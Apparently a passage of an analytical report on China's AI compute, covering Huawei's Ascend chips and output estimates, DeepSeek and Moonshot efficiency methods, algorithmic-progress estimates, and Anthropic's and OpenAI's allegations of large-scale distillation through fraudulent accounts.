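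### Packaging

A packaging plant mounts the dies and memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have done this kind of work for decades, and many of the tools for the newest methods fall outside the export controls.

Huawei needs to get most of its future performance gains from packaging. It plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packages with more parts are more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

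Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. In September 2026 it introduced its first phone chip built this way, and it says that transistor density rose by 53.5%, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend before 2030. AI chips are much larger than phone chips and draw hundreds of watts rather than perhaps 10. In the yield example above, about half of the two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% would work if the dies were 800 mm². Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, on a much finer TSMC process.

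### Performance per chip and yearly output

The table compares the chips by their speed in 4-bit operations. Four-bit is the least precise format they support and is used mainly for inference. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.

| Chip | Available | 4-bit petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | August 2026 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
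| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | About 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 288 GB | 19–22 TB/s |

The figures for the 960DT's memory come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and those for Rubin come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The 950DT reaches about one petaflop at 8-bit precision, half as much as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Its specifications are also weaker than those of its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

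Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. On paper, the 910C has almost 80% of an H100's 16-bit performance, but DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60% in practice, according to McGuire.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | Nvidia chips | Ascend computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Just under 4% |
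| McGuire, median | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |

McGuire made his forecast in December 2025 from public projections of production. Epoch AI later added up the memory available to Huawei from each source, including stockpiled and smuggled HBM. McGuire's aggressive case has a third more Ascend chips than Epoch AI's estimate but about the same share, because he also expected more from Nvidia. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for the share is 6%.

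Estimates for 2025 differ even more. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to count chips that Huawei assembled from dies made in Taiwan.

In Epoch AI's 2026 figures, 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips still use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Most of these are 910Cs, so together they account for more than two-fifths of the computing power. Of the rest, 750,000 are 950PRs without true HBM and 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

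Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's computing output would be almost 200 times smaller than Nvidia's in 2026 and about 100 times smaller in 2028. Smuggling could increase Huawei's output, but even if it smuggled in ten times as much foreign HBM as its expected Chinese supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. By then, weak chips would limit Huawei more than scarce memory would, since Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

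Sales figures within China look better for Huawei because Nvidia, its largest competitor, sells so little there. The research firm IDC gave Nvidia 34% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28% in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」*, a Taiwanese news report. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share at zero, though he may have meant only current sales of its AI processors.

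### Linking more chips together

A large model runs across many chips, which constantly exchange data. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's systems lose both its chips and the fast links between them. Huawei makes its own network equipment, and its strategy is to connect more chips than Nvidia does.

The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Their totals for 16-bit arithmetic, the format commonly used in training, are:

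384 × 0.78 petaflops ≈ 300 petaflops

72 × 2.5 petaflops = 180 petaflops

Huawei's system has about 1.7 times the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's and about twice the total memory bandwidth, although each Huawei chip has a bandwidth of only 3.2 terabytes a second, against 8 for each Nvidia chip. It draws nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, so each operation takes more than twice as much electricity. China has plenty of generating capacity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than the extra chips, which are scarce. The system uses 384 chips to do the work of about 120 of Nvidia's.

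Both systems let every chip send data to any other at full speed, though each chip's link is slower in Huawei's system, at 0.4 terabytes a second compared with 0.9. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips, no longer guarantees full speed between every pair. It groups chips in racks of 64 and then pods of 1,024, and traffic between distant chips shares connections. The system's speed therefore depends on software that keeps most communication between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

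A system of 8,192 Ascend 950s has only as much 4-bit performance on paper as about 470 Rubin chips, or between six and seven Nvidia racks. Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026 would fill about 180 of these 8,192-chip systems.

At its September 2026 conference, Huawei announced the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which connects up to 4,096 chips and is rated at 8,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren*. That is about the same total as 8,192 Ascend 950s, from half as many chips. Each chip provides roughly two petaflops, about the same as an H100. Huawei also moved the optical equipment closer to the processors and replaced about 48,000 conventional modules with 5,500 of its own. The company says this saves over 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip.

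Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its earlier systems, which are based on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each had the full 384 chips, they would contain more than 384,000 chips in total.

### From CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's collection of compilers, mathematical libraries and programming tools. CUDA is designed for Nvidia's chips, so a developer who moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt its code to the equivalent, CANN. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and it is much less mature than CUDA. Poor software leaves chips waiting for data or for each other, so some of their performance goes unused.

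To make the move easier, Huawei gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for the way CUDA programs organise their work. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its routines for calculation and for communication between chips. It also uses TileLang, a language that lets programmers write a routine once and compile it for chips from several makers. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) points out that DeepSeek tested the communication routines on a hand-tuned experimental system, and that tests of components don't show how well the chips can train a whole model.

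According to Exame, *The Information* reported that Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices to learn what its models need from future chips. Nvidia improved CUDA through similar work with leading American developers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN could improve in the same way now that the controls push more Chinese work onto Ascend chips. This is one basis for the claim that the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency. But Epoch AI found that Chinese laboratories still chose Nvidia chips when they could get them.

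### Running models on Ascend chips

Inference has moved to Chinese chips faster than training has. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's hardware before releasing the model in April 2026. In December it published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips for large numbers of users, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

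TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek measured the chip at about 30% of a Blackwell chip's speed in decode and about a third in prefill, where it processed 26,030 tokens (pieces of text) a second against Blackwell's 77,740. Both ratios are higher than the 950DT's arithmetic rating would suggest. In decode, it helps that the chip has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth, a smaller gap than in arithmetic. Better software and spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32 raised decode speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second per chip.

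DeepSeek is Huawei's partner and a major customer, so these results need independent confirmation. A service that needs three Ascends in place of one Blackwell can still work well if it can get enough of them. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

### Training on Ascend chips

Pretraining is a harder test than prefill and decode, which can be spread over many separate groups of chips. A training run is a single job in which thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest.

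Developers have completed long training runs on Chinese-designed chips. In 2025 Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Both accounts come from the companies involved, and some of the Ascend chips may have contained dies made by TSMC. Neither model rivaled the leading American ones.

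DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In 2026, according to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all of its weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is a smaller task than pretraining, which the model had already been through, so the result doesn't show that Ascends can train such a model from scratch.

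DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be the first flagship from a leading independent Chinese developer to be pretrained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Unnamed industry sources told the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily* about the plan in November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls it a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

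Chip supply could cause delays. Some companies that recently ordered 950DTs will wait until the second half of 2027, and in early December Huawei was still testing the large training systems it built around the chip, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. DeepSeek has announced plans for at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. On paper, these would equal about 80,000 H100s. If they ran as efficiently as the chips that trained V3, they could match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in about seven months.

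Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. That year, Huawei will probably have used up its stockpiled foreign memory, CXMT is due to expand HBM production, and the 960DT should go on sale. The new limits on renting chips abroad will also give Chinese developers more reason to try Ascend for pretraining. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term. He told VOA that the "real benchmark" would be how well models perform when trained fully on Chinese chips.

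## Research that gets more from fewer chips

A developer that can't get enough chips can try to reach the same performance with less computing. The best-documented case is V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company reduced arithmetic, memory use and the time chips spend waiting for each other.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

An ordinary "dense" language model uses all of its parameters, or weights, to process each token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model that large would perform better.

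This design helps a developer that is short of arithmetic capacity, but it worsens shortages of memory and of bandwidth between chips. The chips must still store all 671 billion parameters, and each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips holding the other experts sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adjusted the router after each training step, making it slightly less likely to pick overloaded experts and slightly more likely to pick underused ones.

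Compressed attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. To avoid repeating calculations, a model stores numbers computed from every earlier token in a key-value cache. Each layer has many attention heads, which use information from earlier tokens, and each head normally has its own set of stored numbers. V3 instead stores one short compressed list per token for all the heads in a layer, plus a few numbers for the token's position. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while the compressed version stores 576, about 57 times fewer. A chip can then handle longer conversations or more users at once.

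DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This reduces memory use and in theory doubles a chip's speed, but it risks larger rounding errors. One unusually large number can force the computer to rescale a whole group, which rounds the small numbers away, so DeepSeek used small groups to limit how many numbers were affected. Its engineers also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of almost 2% in one test. They fixed this by regularly moving the running totals to more precise circuits. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

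The last saving was in communication. Sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the computing, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that moves one batch of data while the chips compute on another. Overlapping all of the communication with computing could almost double the training speed, and DeepSeek says DualPipe overlaps nearly all of it.

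DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers. The links between chips in the same server carried 160 gigabytes a second, but the network between servers carried only 50. Each token crossed the slower network once per server, and the faster links then passed it to the right chips.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's widely quoted cost for V3 is a simple multiplication:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

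Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The $2 is an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of developing R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs helped to train V3. The figure is therefore roughly what it would cost to repeat the run on rented chips using a method that had already been developed. A company that had to develop the method itself would spend far more.

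The number of chip-hours is plausible, though some people have doubted even that. To perform about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that many chip-hours, each chip would have needed to average about 340 trillion operations a second, only 17% of its 8-bit maximum.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token. Training Llama therefore took about 11 times as much arithmetic, so the two companies got about the same amount of arithmetic from each chip-hour. Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 usually lose more time to communication between chips, so 8-bit training and better scheduling probably kept V3 from losing part of its savings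 in chip-hours.

It is harder to explain why V3 performed so well with so little arithmetic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that mixture-of-experts only halves the compute needed for a given performance. If that is right, much of the elevenfold gap came from something else, such as better data or training methods, or from Meta using more compute than it needed.

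### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released its next generation, V4, in two sizes in April 2026. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. This took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter less than V3's pretraining, but the pretrained model still beat that of V3.2, an updated version of V3, on 17 of the 24 benchmarks reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These are the company's own tests, and V4-Flash did worse on some of the coding and mathematics ones.

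The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. It took about three times as many operations to pretrain as V3, so DeepSeek used its better methods partly to build a bigger model.

V4 saves the most computation and memory when it reads very long texts. Some of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry, then use only the 1,024 most relevant entries for each new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, which turns a million tokens into about 7,800 entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The smaller cache is particularly useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarcer than computing power.

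DeepSeek also refined its method of overlapping communication between chips with computation. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the method made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip with the Ascend 950DT's one petaflop of 8-bit arithmetic would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second, well below the 400 that the older 910C already has. For this kind of model, Huawei's slower links may matter less than its chips' weaker arithmetic.

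Moonshot built larger models. It trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). K2 has one trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Its successor, Kimi K3, was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot claims in *Kimi K3* (2026) that better architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance.

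Part of that gain comes from using only 16 of 896 experts for each token, and part from a form of attention that needs less computation because it keeps a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the published model's 93 layers use this form of attention. It also reports 104 billion active parameters, more than three times K2's number. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the run took over three times as many operations despite the better methods.

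That was deliberate, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of Moonshot's paper. Moonshot argued that developers of open-weight models had neglected pretraining and would fall further behind unless they built larger models. Efficient training does not remove the need for chips to serve customers. The newsletter reports that a shortage of compute forced the company to stop taking new subscribers after the launch. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips. It charged $15 per million tokens of output, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount alternative.

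### Whether the shortage caused these methods

Most of the ideas behind DeepSeek's V3 are older than the chip shortage or came from companies that had plenty of chips. Google researchers published mixture-of-experts models in 2017 and 2021. The 8-bit number format dates from 2022, and researchers outside DeepSeek had trained language models with it before V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced the origins of 17 of V3's pretraining innovations and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. Even that share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work.

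DeepSeek's own contributions include compressed attention, a version of mixture-of-experts with smaller experts, and DualPipe. All of them came after October 2022, which fits the idea that scarcity encouraged them. But few of them address the H800's one real handicap, its slower links between chips in the same server. Compressed attention and 8-bit training would help an American company with H100s just as much.

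DeepSeek's clearest response to the slower links was to save enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer's arithmetic among several chips and depends heavily on those links. The four-server limit and DualPipe mainly deal with the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed down and which is also a bottleneck in H100 clusters.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Meta's choice of a dense design for Llama 3.1 is consistent with the idea that a company with more chips can use a simpler design that needs more computing power. But Google was working on mixture-of-experts without a chip shortage, and the other leading American laboratories publish too little for a fair comparison.

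The shortage probably made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, as the theory of induced innovation predicts, and it almost certainly influenced how the company used its H800s. There is much less reason to think that its efficiency methods exist only because of the controls. With twice as many chips, DeepSeek would probably have used most of these methods anyway, in a larger model.

### Effective compute

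Researchers combine chips and methods in a measure called effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, and A is efficiency relative to some starting date. If better methods let a developer reach the same performance with a third of the operations, A is 3 and each operation counts as three from the starting date.

Suppose a developer has one eighth of its rival's chips, and its efficiency triples every year. It reaches the rival's present level after t years, where:

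(1/8) × 3^t = 1, so t = ln 8 / ln 3 ≈ 1.9 years

By then the rival has usually advanced too. If it adopts the same methods, its effective compute also triples every year and it stays eight times ahead. The rival is likely to adopt them when developers publish them, as DeepSeek did.

A developer with fewer chips can catch up only if its efficiency improves faster than its rival's. Suppose it keeps some methods secret, so that its efficiency triples every year while the rival's doubles. The gap shrinks by a factor of 1.5 a year and takes about five years to close, provided neither side adds chips. If the rival increases its chip supply by 50% a year, the gap never closes. Like the wartime substitutes for nitrates and rubber, efficiency therefore helps most when the goal stays fixed.

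### How fast methods improve

Researchers cannot directly observe how much better methods contribute to AI progress. They usually estimate how much AI performance has improved, subtract the part explained by extra computing power, and attribute the rest to better methods.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. They think this figure may greatly understate progress, because it leaves out tasks that older methods could not do at any realistic scale.

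The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which used data on hundreds of models. It implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Barnett cites the same paper for the tripling per year used in the example above. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the two effects are hard to separate. In a 2025 critique cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments and literature review explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small training runs.

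The table converts each estimate to a yearly average and shows how long it would take, at that rate, to make up for an eightfold shortage of chips.

| Estimate | Total gain | Average gain per year | Years to make up an eightfold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012–2019 | 44 times | 1.7 times | 3.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language, 2012–2023 | 22,000 times | 2.5 times | 2.3 |
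| The same, lowered tenfold | 2,200 times | 2.0 times | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small language models, 2012–2023 | Under 100 times | At most 1.5 times | At least 5 |
| Moonshot AI, K2 to K3, 2025–2026 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.3 |

Moonshot's figure is a company's claim about its own product, and one pair of models can't establish a trend. The first four rows end in 2023 or earlier and average over periods when progress may have been uneven. They also mostly measure the compute needed to train a model, and provide little information about the chips needed to run it.

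### Cheap to discover, but better at scale

Barnett tried to measure how much compute researchers need to find new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

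The best example is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H800 working at the average speed of V3's training run could do that many operations in about 32 hours.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which spreads the memory used in training a model over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

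Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries. His estimates of the computing power used to develop earlier methods leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything closed laboratories keep secret, so the true amounts were higher, perhaps much higher. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully.

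His data also suggest that discovery is requiring more computing. Among experiments that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The hardware used for all the experiments grew about 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. That is more than the remote-access rule's threshold of roughly 760, but far fewer than leading developers own.

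Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing a method saves once someone has discovered it, by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design called the LSTM, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold.

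By contrast, the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2017's models, the projected advantage was about 77-fold.

The other method that helped more at larger scale was a better rule for dividing extra compute between model size and training data. Developers had followed a 2020 recommendation to put most of it into larger models, until DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that they should increase model size and data in equal proportion. This rule and the move to Transformers account for 88% of the progress, measured logarithmically, that Gundlach and colleagues could explain at 2023 scale. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than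 those with little.

This projection extends a trend measured on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters to models thousands of times bigger. It also depends on an assumption about which rule past developers followed when allocating compute. Ho and colleagues looked for the same kind of scale effect in their data on past models and found it negligible.

The two findings are compatible. The Transformer took very little computing to invent, but its advantage grew as developers trained larger models. A small team can therefore discover a valuable method and still benefit from it less than a richer rival. The team may also fail to notice how valuable the method is if it can run tests only on small models.

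*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better methods help only a developer with enough compute to use them. In the notation above:

E = min(A, C) × C

Suppose A is 8 for everyone, and the leader has 8 units of compute while the follower has 1. The leader's effective compute is 8 × 8 = 64, and the follower's is 1 × 1 = 1. An eightfold gap in chips becomes a 64-fold gap in effective compute, and further improvements in A don't raise the follower's effective compute until it gets more chips. In this version, the follower in the earlier example would never reach its rival's present level through better methods alone.

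Chinese developers are probably not in that position. V3's training run was hundreds of millions of times larger than the smallest runs Gundlach and colleagues used to fit their trends, so DeepSeek already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. A more realistic concern is that future methods will help only at a scale that American companies can reach and Chinese ones can't.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what developers would discover during a long shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers who expected to stay short of chips might instead look for methods that work best in smaller runs.

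## Distillation from foreign models

Distillation trains a model on the answers of another model. It lets a developer copy from a rival some of what it would otherwise have to work out for itself, even with the most efficient methods. American developers sell access to most of their models over the internet, so a Chinese developer that can open an account can collect answers without restricted chips, though it still needs chips to train its own model on those answers.

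### From the teacher's answers to a trained student

The developer first gathers prompts, the questions and tasks it will send to the teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open-weight model Olmo 3, says good prompts are often the hardest part to get. A useful coding prompt, for example, may need working software for the model to edit and tests to check whether the edit worked.

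The developer then collects the teacher's answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them, and throws out the bad ones. A program can check answers in mathematics and coding, while in other subjects another model usually scores them. The developer next trains the student by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, as in pretraining. Lambert says these datasets have typically contained about a million prompts. The student also picks up the teacher's habits of speech, which Lambert says is why some Chinese models claim to be Claude, the model made by the American developer Anthropic.

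Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used the word distillation for something more specific in 2015. Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The student tries to match all three numbers by minimising

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for each possible token x and q(x) is the student's. A student that sees only the finished text learns that the teacher wrote "Canberra", and minimises −log q(Canberra). It never finds out that Sydney was the likeliest mistake. Companies that sell access to a model don't give customers the information needed for the 2015 method, so Lambert prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

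After fine-tuning, the developer continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to come from the student because the aim is to change what the student tends to do, and a perfect solution from the teacher doesn't show where the student goes wrong. Producing the attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, and a developer can't get them from a rival's model.

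Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers can still reduce the computing needed to start reinforcement learning. If a student solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts have only about a 1.6% chance of including a success, so most of the computing produces nothing to reward. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. But Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek managed without a teacher's answers in its original R1 research. It trained one version from a pretrained model using reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though less efficiently and with odder results.

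### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI began complaining privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That year a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" created R1 by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026). On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work by new and better-hidden methods, Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

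In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, mostly aimed at coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges and used some of them to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

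On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. A report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, puts the total at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese developers. Its counts for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges.

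| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
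| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The June and September figures for Alibaba partly overlap, so they can't be added together. They are consistent if the campaign grew. The June figure of 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days averages about 640,000 a day, and the September figure of 151 million in three months averages about 1.6 million a day. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day.

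Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as coming from their own models, and saving those answers for training. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Not every exchange with Claude gave a student model an example to learn from. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs, which is closer to research assistance than to distillation. However, Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the same developers may have used other companies' models.

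Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced part of the earlier Moonshot campaign by matching the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check these claims.

### Replies, interests and the Chinese documents

Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June either. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to a US official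 cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Straits Times.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) offers a fuller defence and accuses Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built early chatbots from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the American coding company Cursor launched a model in March 2026 without at first disclosing that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. These comparisons are fair on the ethics of copying, but they don't address the use of fraudulent accounts, and Moonshot had published the weights that Cursor used.

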